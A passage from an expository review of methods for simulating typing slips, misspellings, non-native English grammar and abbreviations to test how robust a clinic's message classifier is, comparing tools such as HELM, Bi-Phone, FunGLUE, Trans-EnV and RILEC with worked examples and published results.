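In the paper's results, the model scored highest with MulTypo in 12 of the 15 combinations of five tasks and three error rates, although the paper describes MulTypo's effect as generally lying between those of the other two methods. MulTypo may therefore make a system look more robust to real errors than it is.

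Other explanations are possible. The Wikipedia collection includes some edits that replaced a word with one of a different meaning, and no model could be expected to recover the original meaning from these. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, which would also give it an advantage in mathematics if the other methods altered them. At 10 percent, the rate closest to ordinary writing, the three methods differed by less than 2 points on sentence inference.

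### Taking misspellings from a list

A rule that replaces letters with neighbouring keys cannot turn "forward" into "farward", because "o" and "a" are at opposite ends of the keyboard. *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* (2023) gives this example from online marketplace searches, along with "thaought" for "thought". It found that errors between distant keys, some of which follow the sound of the word, were too common to ignore.

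*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark usually called HELM, takes common misspellings from Wikipedia's list, which gives the correct word for each misspelling. HELM reverses the list so that looking up a correct word returns its known misspellings. If a word in the text is in the reversed list, HELM replaces it with probability 0.1, picking one of its misspellings at random.

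Many words aren't in the list, so the true error rate is below 10 percent. If three of the eight words in the chest-pain message had entries, the program would on average alter 0.3 words per message, or 3.75 percent of the words. It would leave the message unchanged 73 percent of the time (0.9³). To reach an average of 8 percent, the tester would have to raise the probability to about 0.21, and all the errors would still fall on the same three words.

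HELM's main robustness test adds misspellings, but it also converts the text to lowercase, shortens phrases such as "it is" to "it's" and replaces each space with one to three spaces. A lower score therefore doesn't show how much of the drop came from misspellings. The clinic would learn more by testing the misspellings separately.

Misspelling lists are weakest on specialist vocabulary. A general list is unlikely to contain misspellings of most drug names, or "methastasis", which a patient wrote in the cancer forum that Park and colleagues studied. Specialist words matter most to the clinic, so it should add the misspellings from its own corrected messages to the list.

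Picking among misspellings at random also makes rare ones as likely as common ones. A program can correct this by counting how often editors fixed each misspelling in edit histories and using the counts to set the probabilities.

Another weakness of HELM's program is that it chooses a spelling separately for each occurrence of a word, although people tend to repeat their misspellings. The tester can fix this by choosing one spelling per word for each simulated writer and using it in all of that writer's messages.

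The clinic needs both methods, in proportions taken from its sample. It also needs a separate rule for apostrophes, the most common source of errors on Yahoo! Answers, because MulTypo doesn't target punctuation. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a free IBM toolkit of 68 ready-made perturbations, including one that turns "don't" into "dont". Another, called "realistic typos", mixes keyboard slips with common misspellings. It is convenient, but the tester can't tell from a single score which kind of error made the classifier perform worse.

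### Slips on phones

Phone typing leaves a different mix of errors. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, compiled error rates from earlier studies in which people copied sentences on touchscreens. Converted into shares of all errors, the rates compare with MulTypo's settings as follows:

| Source of errors | Wrong letter | Extra letter | Missing letter | Swapped letters |
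|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo's settings | 28% | 15% | 28% | 28% |
| Young adults, no correcting | 88% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| People aged 67 to 89, no correcting | 27% | 22% | 51% | 0% |
| People with Parkinson's disease, no correcting | 59% | 32% | 5% | 3% |
| Phone users correcting by hand | 47% | 26% | 25% | 2% |
| Phone users with autocorrect | 42% | 28% | 27% | 2% |

The groups who couldn't correct their typing had only 8 to 15 people each, so the share of each type of slip is a rough estimate. But swapped letters were rare in every group, while they make up more than a quarter of the slips MulTypo generates. A tester imitating phone users should include very few swaps and make wrong letters the most common slip. Older patients may need a separate profile, since they mostly left letters out.

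Error rates depend on how carefully people type. Palin, Feit and colleagues, in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, had 37,370 volunteers copy sentences on a typing-test website, and the finished text had an error rate of 2.3 percent. If that is a share of characters and the errors were spread evenly, about 11 percent of five-letter words would contain one. In a laboratory study of 30 Finnish speakers that Shi and colleagues used, the error rate was 0.56 percent of keystrokes, or about 3 percent of five-letter words. The website volunteers had little reason to reread their sentences, and a patient describing chest pain may be too rushed or upset to reread theirs. For messages typed on phones, the clinic should therefore test slips in up to about 10 percent of words, rather than stopping at 5 percent.

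Some programs simulate where a finger lands instead of drawing from a list of neighbouring keys. *KeySense* (2026) records where people's fingertips land when they aim for each letter and fits a probability distribution to the distances from the key's centre. To generate a slip, the program draws a landing point from that distribution. If the point falls on another key, the program types the wrong letter, and if it falls between keys, it leaves the letter out. The distribution can also produce extra taps. This method doesn't require assuming that slips stay within a row. But the measurements come from people typing with ten fingers resting on a touchscreen, so they don't describe two-thumb typing.

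Shah and de Melo (2020), in *Correcting the Autocorrect*, use letter counts from 39,171 pairs of typos and corrections from Twitter instead of modelling the finger. For each letter, they estimate how often people replace it and what they type instead. For example, if people replaced "t" 0.5 percent of the time, and 60 percent of those replacements were "r", the program would turn the "t" of "chest" into "r" with probability 0.3 percent (0.005 × 0.6). The tester multiplies all the probabilities by a weight to reach the desired error rate. The counts include replacements between distant keys, so the method can also produce errors like "farward". Swapped letters were rare in the Twitter pairs, as they are on phones.

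Shah and de Melo set their error rates per letter, which can mislead a tester who expects a per-word rate. Their "low" rate of 3.75 percent per letter altered almost 16 percent of words.

### Real-word errors and autocorrect

Real-word errors that spellcheckers miss can occur when a writer confuses "their" with "there", when a missing letter turns "breathe" into "breath", or when autocorrect changes one word into another.

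Average accuracy can hide the effect of these errors. Tran used *perturber* to swap commonly confused words in multiple-choice science questions. Each model's accuracy barely changed, but around fifty of its answers did, with about as many going from right to wrong as from wrong to right. For the clinic, sorting one more urgent message correctly doesn't make up for missorting another.

People's raw typing on phones is much worse than what they send, because autocorrect fixes many of the errors. *Proofread* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an error rate of 8 to 9 percent of letters before correction. At that rate, more than a third of five-letter words would contain an error. A program that inserts raw slips therefore imitates text that recipients rarely see.

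*Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (2017) explains how the software chooses a word. The software estimates which keys the person may have meant to tap, and a language model estimates which words are likely in the sentence. The software replaces the typed word with the best candidate only if its confidence is high enough. Suppose that, based on the taps, "far" is three times as likely as "fat", but based on the language model, "fat" is five times as likely as "far" after "you're". The combined odds are five to three for "fat", so the software could change "you're far" to "you're fat".

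Researchers have built several generators that deal with autocorrect, but none of them was designed to test classifiers:

| Generator | How it treats autocorrect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Restores the intended word if the typed one is within two edits of it | Never produces a wrong word |
| Shah and de Melo | Replaces a typo with a spellchecker's highest-ranked wrong suggestion | Makes wrong corrections far too common |
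| *Proofread* | Passes slips through a simulator of Google's phone keyboard | Relies on Google's own software |

The rule that Shi and colleagues use makes autocorrect look better than it is. Turning autocorrect on cut the errors left in their simulated text from 5.6 to 2.3 percent of keystrokes. Among real phone users, the error rate was 3.4 percent both with and without autocorrect. This doesn't show that autocorrect is useless, because the users with autocorrect contributed only 148 typing samples and may have differed from the others in other ways. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may miss errors that autocorrect creates, for instance when someone accidentally hits the space bar and the software "corrects" half a word.

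Shah and de Melo wanted hard examples for training a program that corrects errors, so when the spellchecker has several suggestions, their method deliberately takes a wrong one. They also produced a version of their data using the spellchecker's top suggestion, right or wrong, which is closer to what a phone does. The spellchecker still doesn't take into account where the finger landed or the rest of the sentence.

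The *Proofread* pipeline comes closest to real phone text. It adds six kinds of slip to clean sentences, including taps that land off-centre, and then lets the simulated keyboard correct what it can. In one example, "how are you doing?" becomes "how. a u dou?", with misplaced spaces and punctuation that MulTypo would not generate.

Without such a simulator, the clinic can pass its generated slips through a spellchecker and accept the top suggestion each time. It should measure the error rate after this step, since the spellchecker will remove many slips. A small set of authentic text is a better check. Vertanen and Kristensson (2019), in *Mining, analyzing, and modeling text written on mobile devices*, collected 341,000 sentences from the web that people had written on iPhones, and compared errors across device types.

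The clinic could also ask people to retype a few hundred clean messages on their own phones with autocorrect on. This would capture slips, bad autocorrections, and the errors that people notice and fix. It would capture few misspellings, because the typists could see the correct spelling.

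## Imitating the spelling and grammar of non-native writers

Keyboard rules and general misspelling lists are the same for all writers of English. To imitate people writing in a second language (L2), a tester also needs to know how their first language (L1) affects their English. Some programs derive misspellings from the sounds of the L1, and others apply grammar rules taken from learners' essays. A tester can also ask a language model to write like a learner.

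### How a first language affects spelling

Languages divide up sounds differently. Spanish speakers use the letters "b" and "v" for the same sound, so a Spanish speaker may hear little difference between "berry" and "very" and has to memorise which letter each word takes. Writers also carry over their first language's rules about how sounds combine. No native Spanish word begins with "s" followed by another consonant, so a patient might write "estomach" for "stomach".

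*Bi-Phone* (Gupta, Sai and colleagues, 2023) cites six studies that found L1 influence on L2 spelling in particular language pairs, such as Spanish speakers writing Russian and English speakers writing Japanese. Many of the errors involved sounds that the writer's L1 lacks. It also cites Chen and colleagues (2017), who used spelling errors in learners' essays to improve a program that guesses a writer's L1. This could only work if speakers of different languages misspell differently. Most research of this kind uses essays from an English test, and people who learned English by ear may rely on sound even more than the test takers do.

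Only some of a non-native writer's misspellings come from their first language. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* draws on a study by Cook (1997), which found that non-native writers make more spelling errors than native speakers, but in similar proportions across broad categories such as missing and swapped letters. A test set for Spanish speakers should therefore include plenty of misspellings that native speakers also make, such as "recieve".

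### Bi-Phone: turning sounds into misspellings

Gupta and colleagues built Bi-Phone to generate L1-influenced misspellings without a learner corpus. It relies on transliteration, which means writing the sounds of a word in another script. To find the sounds that speakers of an L1 might confuse, it takes these steps:

1. It transliterates an English word into the script of the L1 and then back into English letters. "Evasion" goes into Bengali script and comes back as "ebason".
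2. It works out the sounds of both spellings and lines them up. The V in "evasion" is now opposite a B.
3. It repeats this for a large dictionary and counts how often each sound turns into each other sound, which gives a probability for every change.
4. It keeps the ten most frequent changes for that L1.

This works because transliteration programs learn from many words in which one letter of the L1 stands for two English sounds. As a result, Bi-Phone finds distinctions that are missing from a script but that speakers may still hear. Tamil, for example, writes "b" and "p" with the same letter, and "g" and "k" with another. "Grabs" comes back from Tamil script as "craps", but Tamil speakers wouldn't necessarily confuse the two words.

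Bi-Phone then calculates how likely each misspelling m of a word w is:

P(m | w) = Σ P(s | s_w) × P(m | s)

Here s_w is the word's standard sequence of sounds, and the sum runs over every sequence s that the writer might have in mind instead. The first factor is the probability that s_w turns into s, and the second is the probability of spelling s as m. Bi-Phone treats each sound independently, so both factors are products over the sounds in the word. The spelling probabilities come from an English pronunciation dictionary. If 60 percent of the K sounds there are spelled "c", that spelling gets a probability of 0.6.

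Take "evicted", which Gupta and colleagues suggest a Bengali speaker might write as "ebicted". Its sounds are IH (the vowel in "bit"), V, IH, K, T, IH and D. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the calculation:

| Standard sound | Sound in the writer's mind | Probability | Spelling | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IH | IH | 0.9 | e | 0.2 |
| V | B | 0.2 | b | 1 |
| IH | IH | 0.9 | i | 0.7 |
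| K | K | 0.9 | c | 0.6 |
| T | T | 0.9 | t | 1 |
| IH | IH | 0.9 | e | 0.2 |
| D | D | 0.9 | d | 1 |

The sound probabilities multiply to 0.106 and the spelling probabilities to 0.0168, so this route to "ebicted" has a probability of about 0.0018. Other routes lead to the same spelling. The first vowel might also change to EH, the vowel in "bet", which English usually spells "e". If that change has a probability of 0.05 and EH is then spelled "e" with a probability of 0.8, the second route adds 0.0004, for a total of 0.0022.

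The total is tiny because a word has so many possible misspellings, but only their ranking matters. If the first IH had a 0.02 probability of appearing as "a", "abicted" would have a probability of about 0.0002 by the main route, less than a tenth of the figure for "ebicted". Bi-Phone keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked spellings and discards any that are correct.

The formula only replaces sounds, so it can't add the extra vowel in "estomach". Because Bi-Phone spells every sound afresh, some of its errors have little to do with the writer's first language. For example, it turns "laughter" into "lafter", which a child who is a native speaker might also write. Hindi speakers found "thay" for "they" highly plausible, and Gupta and colleagues attribute the misspelling to a change from the consonant in "they" to the one in "thin". But English spells both consonants "th", so the only visible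 error is in the vowel.

### Whether native speakers find the misspellings plausible

For each first language, Gupta et al. showed 150 words paired with misspellings to colleagues who spoke that language. Five people rated the Hindi pairs, three rated the Tamil pairs and three rated the Bengali pairs. A misspelling counted as plausible if most raters accepted it.

| Sound change | Hindi | Tamil | Bengali |
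|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel changes only in stress | 95–100% | – | 100% |
| "th" as in "they" to "th" as in "thin" | 54% | – | 62% |
| v to b | – | – | 58% |
| z to s | – | – | 50% |
| g to k | – | 47% | – |
| b to p | – | 39% | – |
| d to t | – | 30% | – |
| "th" as in "they" to d | – | 0% | – |

Only changes in stress got near-perfect scores, and English spelling doesn't mark stress. When one consonant was swapped for another, the raters accepted between half and two thirds of the Hindi and Bengali misspellings and under half of the Tamil ones. The low Tamil scores fit the suspicion that some of those confusions come from the script.

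The raters also often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.40 for Hindi, 0.37 for Tamil and 0.34 for Bengali, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With only three raters and agreement this weak, replacing one rater could reverse many of the majority votes. The instructions also gave the change from "v" to "b" as an example of what Bengali speakers do, which may have raised the Bengali score. A tester should treat Bi-Phone's output as a list of candidates and ask several speakers of the L1 to remove the implausible ones.

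Gupta and colleagues then generated ten Hindi-influenced misspellings for each of thousands of common English words and searched for them in 31.8 million web sentences that contained at least one word missing from an English dictionary. A match could be a different word. "Vare", for instance, could be a misspelling of "where" or an old name for a weasel. The team therefore checked how often the correct word appears between the same two neighbouring words. With a lenient threshold, they found matches in 362,472 sentences, or 1.14 percent of the total, and human raters confirmed about 70 percent of a sample.

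So people do write many of these misspellings. The search doesn't show that Hindi speakers wrote them, because the team didn't know who the writers were and didn't run the same search with misspellings generated for another first language.

### FunGLUE: language tasks with misspelled words

Gupta and colleagues used Bi-Phone to misspell words in seven of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tasks, and called the result FunGLUE. They altered only one part of each item, such as the question but not the passage that answers it, because people often type misspelled questions about well-edited text. They left short words and the training texts unchanged, used only misspellings typical of Hindi and Bengali speakers, and checked every pair by hand.

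FunGLUE aims to misspell 30 percent of the words in the chosen part, and the actual rate ranges from 25 to 36 percent by task. That is higher than the error rate of any group in the KaziText corpora, so FunGLUE is a stress test.

The team tested two models that were current in 2023 and tiny by today's standards. mT5 reads text in word fragments and ByT5 reads it byte by byte. These are their accuracies in percent on three tasks that resemble classification:

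| Task | mT5, clean | mT5, misspelled | ByT5, clean | ByT5, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes or no from a passage | 78.1 | 68.8 | 79.2 | 74.0 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 74.4 | 67.9 | 81.2 | 70.4 |
| Judging whether a word has the same sense twice | 68.0 | 63.6 | 70.9 | 66.5 |

On a fourth task, mT5's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 80.4 percent, but the test had only 56 items, so the drop amounts to seven answers.

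Correcting the spelling first didn't reliably help. Even when Gupta and colleagues told a correction program exactly which words were wrong, its corrections further lowered mT5's accuracy on sentence inference, from 67.9 to 65.3 percent. The program often replaced a misspelling with a word even further from the intended one. Training ByT5 to predict how words sound worked better. This extra training included no deliberately misspelled text, but it raised ByT5's accuracy on sentence inference with misspellings from 70.4 to 76.2 percent. mT5 didn't benefit in the same way.

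The gain for ByT5 suggests that a model handles these errors better if it has learned which spellings sound alike. But Gupta and colleagues didn't test ordinary misspellings at the same rate, so FunGLUE doesn't show whether misspellings influenced by a writer's first language reduce performance more.

### Trans-EnV: grammar rules for ten first languages

Spelling is only part of L2 writing. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that rewrites standard English in the grammar and vocabulary of learners. It covers native speakers of Arabic, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish at two levels of English, A (basic) and B (intermediate). It also covers 18 regional dialects, such as Irish and Newfoundland English.

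The rules for each group of learners depend on their level and first language (L1). For the level, the team used a catalogue of 1,222 grammatical skills that lists when learners usually acquire each one. To imitate level A, the program removes constructions that learners master only at B or C. For the L1, the team ran an automatic grammar checker on three collections of learners' essays, sorted the errors it found into 42 types, and looked for types significantly linked to one L1 among writers at the same level. This gave about ten rules for each L1 and level. The rules for Spanish speakers include leaving out the subject, leaving out a preposition, and using a singular noun where English needs a plural.

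GPT-4 turned each rule into instructions with two parts. The first asks whether the rule applies to a sentence, and the second explains how to make the change. To alter a text, Trans-EnV then takes these steps:

1. A language model replaces advanced words with simpler ones until no more than 15 percent of the words are above the target level. If it can't, the program drops the text.
2. The program puts the grammar rules in random order.
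3. The model applies the first rule if it fits the sentence, and otherwise skips it.
4. A second language model checks whether the text has kept its meaning. If not, the program undoes the change.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 with each remaining rule.

The rules miss errors that the grammar checker can't recognise. No rule in the Spanish list would produce "I no can breathe" or "it hurts me the chest". Some rules may also be due to chance. The team accepted a link to an L1 if it had less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance, so testing 42 types would produce about two false links for each L1 and level, unless the team corrected for multiple tests. One rule, writing "couple times" for "a couple of times", appears in the lists for Arabic, French, German and Italian, although many Americans write it too.

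Three people checked 150 altered texts, 25 from each of six language models. By majority vote, 132 of them (88 percent) followed the rule and kept the meaning. For the model that Lee and colleagues used in their experiments, 23 of 25 did. The raters didn't judge whether a speaker of the L1 would write such a sentence, so these figures are little evidence of realism.

The meaning checker was less reliable. People agreed with it on 83.6 percent of the texts it had accepted, so about one in six had lost some meaning. Its instructions were to ignore missing prepositions, which can be risky in a clinic. If a rule turned "I cannot sleep without the tablets" into "I cannot sleep the tablets", the checker might accept the change.

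### Why scores fell so far on Trans-EnV

Lee and colleagues made learner-English and dialect versions of six question-answering tests and tried them on seven language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The learner versions lowered scores by an average of 10.9 points on tests of knowledge and 22.6 points on tests of reasoning, while the dialect versions lowered them by only 1.3 and 4.7 points. The largest drop the paper reports for learner English, "46.3 percent", is in percentage points. It matches Qwen2.5-72B's fall on WinoGrande from 83.7 percent on standard English to an average of 37.4 percent across the ten first languages at level B.

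Non-native grammar probably isn't the main cause of that drop. WinoGrande offers two answers to each question, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. All seven models averaged less than that at both levels. The vocabulary step may have removed information that the models needed. WinoGrande questions depend on small details, such as which of two people or objects a sentence refers to. If the program replaces "sofa" with "seat" in the question but leaves "sofa" among the answers, neither answer seems to fit. The models could also reply "none of the above", which would count as wrong and could push a score below 50 percent.

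The dialect versions help to test this explanation because they skip the vocabulary step. These are WinoGrande scores for two of the models:

| Version | Vocabulary simplified | Grammar rules applied per text | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | No | 0 | 82.3 | 91.1 |
| Newfoundland English | No | 7.6 | 63.1 | 68.3 |
| Italian speakers, level A | Yes | 1.2 | 49.9 | 47.8 |
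| Spanish speakers, level A | Yes | 3.6 | 47.1 | 45.0 |

Newfoundland English had over six times as many grammar changes as the Italian version but lowered the models' scores far less. The Spanish version had three times as many as the Italian one, and the models scored only about 3 points lower. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from something the learner versions share and the dialects lack, and the vocabulary step is the obvious candidate.

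The results in school mathematics also suggest that some questions had become unanswerable. On standard English, the seven models scored between 91.1 and 96.4 percent. On the level A versions, six of the seven averaged between 74.9 and 76.7 percent. If learner grammar were only harder to read, the stronger models should have scored higher. Scores this close together are more likely if the same questions had lost a number or a relation between numbers.

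Lee and colleagues don't report scores for texts with only the vocabulary changed, which would answer the question. The dropped texts also make comparisons harder, since only 75 percent of the WinoGrande questions were kept at level A. But 98 percent were kept at level B, where scores were just as low, so the missing questions can't explain the lower scores.

The vocabulary step is realistic in that learners do lack words and leave things out of their messages. A beginner who doesn't know "numb" might write that an arm "feels bad". But if a nurse couldn't tell how urgent that message was, the classifier's mistake would be weak evidence of how well it handles L2 English. The clinic should test simplified vocabulary separately and count only messages that people can still label.

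The comparison between first languages has a similar problem, because the ranking may mostly reflect how many changes the program made. Lee and colleagues found smaller drops in scores for French and Italian speakers than for Arabic and Turkish speakers, and suggest that this is because models are trained on more French and Italian text. But the program applied only about one rule per text for French and Italian, against about three for Arabic and Turkish. Spanish is about as easy as French for English speakers to learn, yet the program applied over three rules per text to the Spanish versions, and in mathematics the models scored about as badly on them as on the Arabic ones.

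### Adding grammar errors at a set rate

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) controls the number of errors directly, using a program that adds four types of error common among learners: wrong or missing articles and similar words, wrong or missing prepositions, wrong verb forms, and misspellings. These types make up 37 to 43 percent of the corrections in three learner corpora, and the program mixes them in the proportions found there. It adjusts its settings until the average error rate is within one percentage point of the target. It never changes protected words, such as those that refer to the people a question is about.

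In one of their tests, which resembles WinoGrande, a model reads a sentence about two people with different jobs and decides which of them a pronoun refers to. With errors in 30 percent of words, the accuracy of five models fell by 3.5 to 11.3 points. These drops are far smaller than those on Trans-EnV, despite the high error rate. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in difficulty and used different models, but it supports the view that learner grammar alone moderately lowers accuracy when the words needed for the answer stay intact.

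The errors lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B more when the correct answer contradicted a gender stereotype. Accuracy fell from 59.8 to 50.5 percent in those cases, compared with a drop from 89.0 to 84.9 percent when the answer matched a stereotype, such as a female housekeeper. Errors seem to make models rely more on learned associations and less on what the sentence states. If the clinic's classifier does the same, it will lose the most accuracy on messages that look routine but aren't.

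At the same error rate, preposition errors alone increased this bias more than the mixture of all four types did. This is another exception to Náplava and colleagues' finding that the error rate matters far more than the mix of error types.

The program doesn't imitate the errors of speakers of any particular first language, and Marcuzzi and colleagues didn't ask people whether the sentences looked realistic. The program suits testers who need a known rate of grammar errors for a mixed group of non-native writers.

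### Errors carried over from Russian

Grammar checkers miss many errors that come from translating word for word. *RILEC* (2026) is a collection of 18,830 English sentences with errors traceable to Russian, of which 6,086 come from students' essays and the rest from programs. It sorts the errors into five types:

| Type | Example | Influence of Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Copied expression | prepared for every of us | Translates a Russian phrase word for word |
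| Confused synonyms | The train can "overcome" a distance | One Russian verb means both "overcome" and "cover" |
| Tense | In 1999 the share decreases | Russian can describe past data in the present tense |
| Transliteration | Money comes to the "cassa" | *Kassa* is Russian for a cash desk |
| Word form | $5 billions | Russian uses a plural here |

Four Russian-speaking linguists independently labelled 500 of the students' sentences, and each pair agreed well, with a kappa between 0.72 and 0.84. That is about twice the kappa among the Bi-Phone raters, though recognising an error in its sentence is easier than judging whether an invented error is plausible.

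Words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning can cause serious errors in medicine. In Russian, *angina* means tonsillitis, so a Russian-speaking patient with a sore throat might write "I have angina", which in English means chest pain caused by a heart problem. The sentence contains no misspelling or grammatical error, and neither Bi-Phone nor Trans-EnV would produce it.

*RILEC* shows how easily generated errors can differ from the ones learners make. To create artificial sentences, it rewarded a small language model for producing each type of error. For transliteration, the model learned to write strings such as "beaute a dramatost of hi teck", which look vaguely foreign but aren't Russian words in English letters. *RILEC* discarded these and instead used a translation program to transliterate randomly chosen nouns. This produces real Russian words, but learners are more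 likely to transliterate words that sound alike in both languages, such as *stadion* for "stadium".

The most useful method for a tester is a dictionary that lists the wrong words that can replace each correct word. A program uses it to swap one word in a clean sentence. The researchers built the dictionary from the corrections in students' essays but added more correct words suggested by a language model, so not every pair comes from a real error. The program also ignores context. It changed "the past period" to "the departed period", which is believable, but it also produced "medical worker in influence on world", which is hard to understand.

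Most of the other artificial sentences in the collection are new rather than altered versions of existing texts, because the researchers made them to train error-detection software. Their errors resemble real ones to some extent, since training on these sentences as well as the students' raised the detector's score on real essays from 55.7 to 74.0 out of 100. But they are unsuitable for testing a classifier, which requires the same message with and without errors.

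### Asking a language model to write like a learner

A tester can also describe a learner to a language model and ask it to rewrite each message as that learner would write it. This takes minutes and works for any L1 covered in the model's training data. But the model may produce a caricature, with too many errors or only the best-known ones.

*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* used this method to imitate beginners who spell English as it would sound in Arabic, Chinese, German, Polish or Spanish. For a Polish speaker, the model rewrote a translation instruction as "Translejt de following lajn from English tu Chinese". The spellings follow Polish rules, but half of the eight words are wrong, including "the" and "to", which are among the first English words people learn. The researchers judged from their own tests that models could imitate such errors, but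 didn't compare the results with learners' writing.

They measured how closely translation quality followed the amount of damage to the instruction, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was 0.75 for phonetic errors, almost the same as the 0.77 for random letter changes, but 0.49 for more ordinary spelling errors and only 0.18 for learners' phrasing. A tester who used the phonetic version to represent all L2 writers would therefore exaggerate their difficulties. Quality scores fell largely because models added unwanted text or explanations, and the translations themselves often stayed sound.

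In *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer interview questions as speakers of seven different first languages, then compared the answers with real learners' English. The models reproduced some patterns found in learners' speech, such as trouble with tenses for Japanese, Korean and Mandarin speakers and unusual noun-verb pairings for Urdu speakers.

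Getting the right patterns doesn't guarantee the right number of errors. Matta, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dango*, asked three models to translate Japanese into the English of a Japanese learner. Another language model then counted errors of seven types in the translations and in real learners' essays. This is how far each model's error rates were from the learners', where 0 means identical:

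| Model | Distance from Japanese learners | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Small Japanese model (1.8 billion parameters) | 0.85 | Makes almost no errors |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | Makes too many errors |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | Closest of the three |

The risk of caricature therefore depends on the model, and a more recent one can come fairly close to real learners. But the seven types don't include missing articles, as in "I went to library", which Japanese speakers typically find difficult. A low distance also doesn't prove that the L1 is convincing. Matta and colleagues trained their own model, Dango, first on Japanese text with most of the English removed and then on English lessons. Its distance from Japanese learners was 0.25, but it was closer to Korean learners (0.11) and Thai learners (0.13).

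Another option is to train a model on real errors. *StudentSim* (2026) uses a database of about 1.18 million essays by 174,000 learners, with their errors left in, to train models that write like students. To add errors to a given text, a tester could train a model to turn corrected sentences back into the learners' original versions. Developers of grammar correctors already use a similar technique to make training data.

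Rule-based programs can also produce caricatures. In one published example, Trans-EnV turns "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" into "Joe has twice many car Robert". It applied each rule everywhere it fitted, but a learner who sometimes forgets a preposition doesn't forget all of them. The clinic can correct this by counting the errors in its own sample of patients' messages. If English needs a preposition in 600 places and the patients left it out in 30 of them, the program should drop 5 percent of prepositions. The clinic can use the same count to check whether a language model's imitations contain too many errors.

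### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on which part of L2 writing the tester wants to imitate and on the writers' L1:

| Method | What it changes | First languages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-Phone | Spelling | Hindi, Bengali and Tamil so far | Many implausible misspellings |
| Trans-EnV | Grammar and vocabulary | Ten, including Spanish and Arabic | Applies rules too often and may remove information |
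| Marcuzzi and colleagues | Articles, prepositions, verbs and spelling | None in particular | Misses the patterns of each L1 |
| Dictionary from *RILEC* | Wrong words, tenses and word forms | Russian | Ignores context |
| Prompted language model | Spelling, grammar and vocabulary | Any that the model knows | Unpredictable number of errors |

None of these covers everything the clinic needs for its Spanish-speaking patients. Bi-Phone can't use transliteration to find which sounds they confuse, because Spanish and English share an alphabet. The second half of the method would still work, since it needs only an English pronunciation dictionary. The clinic could list the sounds that Spanish speakers confuse, such as "b" and "v", use its corrected messages to estimate how often each confusion occurs, and put those estimates into the formula.

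For grammar, it could use Trans-EnV's Spanish rules without the vocabulary step and apply each one as often as the matching error appears in its sample. It would have to write extra rules for patterns the grammar checker missed, such as "I no can". A language model could suggest more candidates, and Spanish-speaking staff could remove any that nobody would write.

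## Imitating abbreviations and other shortened online writing

Shortened writing follows shared conventions, so a tester has to find out which forms people use and how often. This is worth doing because abbreviations can do more harm than typos, as they did to the small models that Altıntaş and colleagues tested. Similarly, in *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) found that abbreviations shifted the next-word predictions of four other small models 1.5 to 2 times as much as typos did.

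### The main forms

*Synthetic Data for English Lexical Normalization* (Dekker and van der Goot, 2020) sorts the non-standard words in English tweets into ten categories, two of which are typing slips and misspellings. The table regroups the other eight and adds initialisms and missing capitals.

| Form | Examples |
|---|---|
| Initialism | imo (in my opinion), BC (breast cancer) |
| Clipped word | vid (video), mins (minutes) |
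| Dropped vowels | ppl (people), btter (better) |
| Number for sound | 2morrow, gr8 |
| Spelling by sound | wut (what), deez (these) |
| Changed ending | thinkin, foreva |
| Missing apostrophe or capital | didnt, i |
| Stretched letters | nooo, thinggg |

Stretching makes a word longer, but it belongs here because, like abbreviation, it is deliberate. It also adds emphasis, so "it hurts sooo much" may be more urgent than "it hurts so much".

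### Habits that change with the year and the platform

Early mobile phones needed several key presses for some letters and limited a message to 160 characters, so "gr8" saved both key presses and characters. On a touchscreen that suggests whole words, "great" can take fewer taps. Many phones also add the apostrophe in "don't" automatically. A test set full of number-for-sound spellings may therefore imitate how people who are now middle-aged wrote as teenagers in 2003. Age matters in other languages too. In Vietnamese, young people's online shorthand is called "teencode".

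The amount of shortening varies, as do the forms. *MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares collections of posts in which annotators wrote the standard form beside each word. The annotators changed 6.9 percent of words in English tweets, 16 percent in Vietnamese posts from sites such as Facebook and TikTok, and 47 percent in Indonesian comments on Instagram. They changed only 12 percent in tweets that mix Indonesian and English. Part of the gap between the two collections containing Indonesian comes from the annotation rules, since the Instagram annotators also corrected capitals. All the percentages include accidental errors, so they are upper limits for deliberate shortening.

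### Why random letter deletion doesn't work

For *Structured Abbreviation Expansion in Context* (Gorman, Kirov and colleagues, 2021), six professional annotators deleted at least 20 characters from each of thousands of Wikipedia sentences while keeping them readable. Over 80 percent of the abbreviations kept every consonant. The most common strategy, dropping all the vowels, accounted for 26 percent, and another 12 percent dropped only a final "e".

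A program that deletes two random letters from "properly" can choose from 28 pairs. Only one pair, "o" and "e", leaves all the consonants in place and gives "prprly", so the chance of getting it is under 4 percent. The program is just as likely to produce "roperl", which nobody would write.

Gorman and colleagues' annotators could only delete letters, so they couldn't write "cuz" or "2morrow". They also shortened over 45 percent of words because the instructions forced them to. The data are therefore good evidence of which letters people drop, but can't be used to estimate how often people shorten words.

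### Reversing a dictionary

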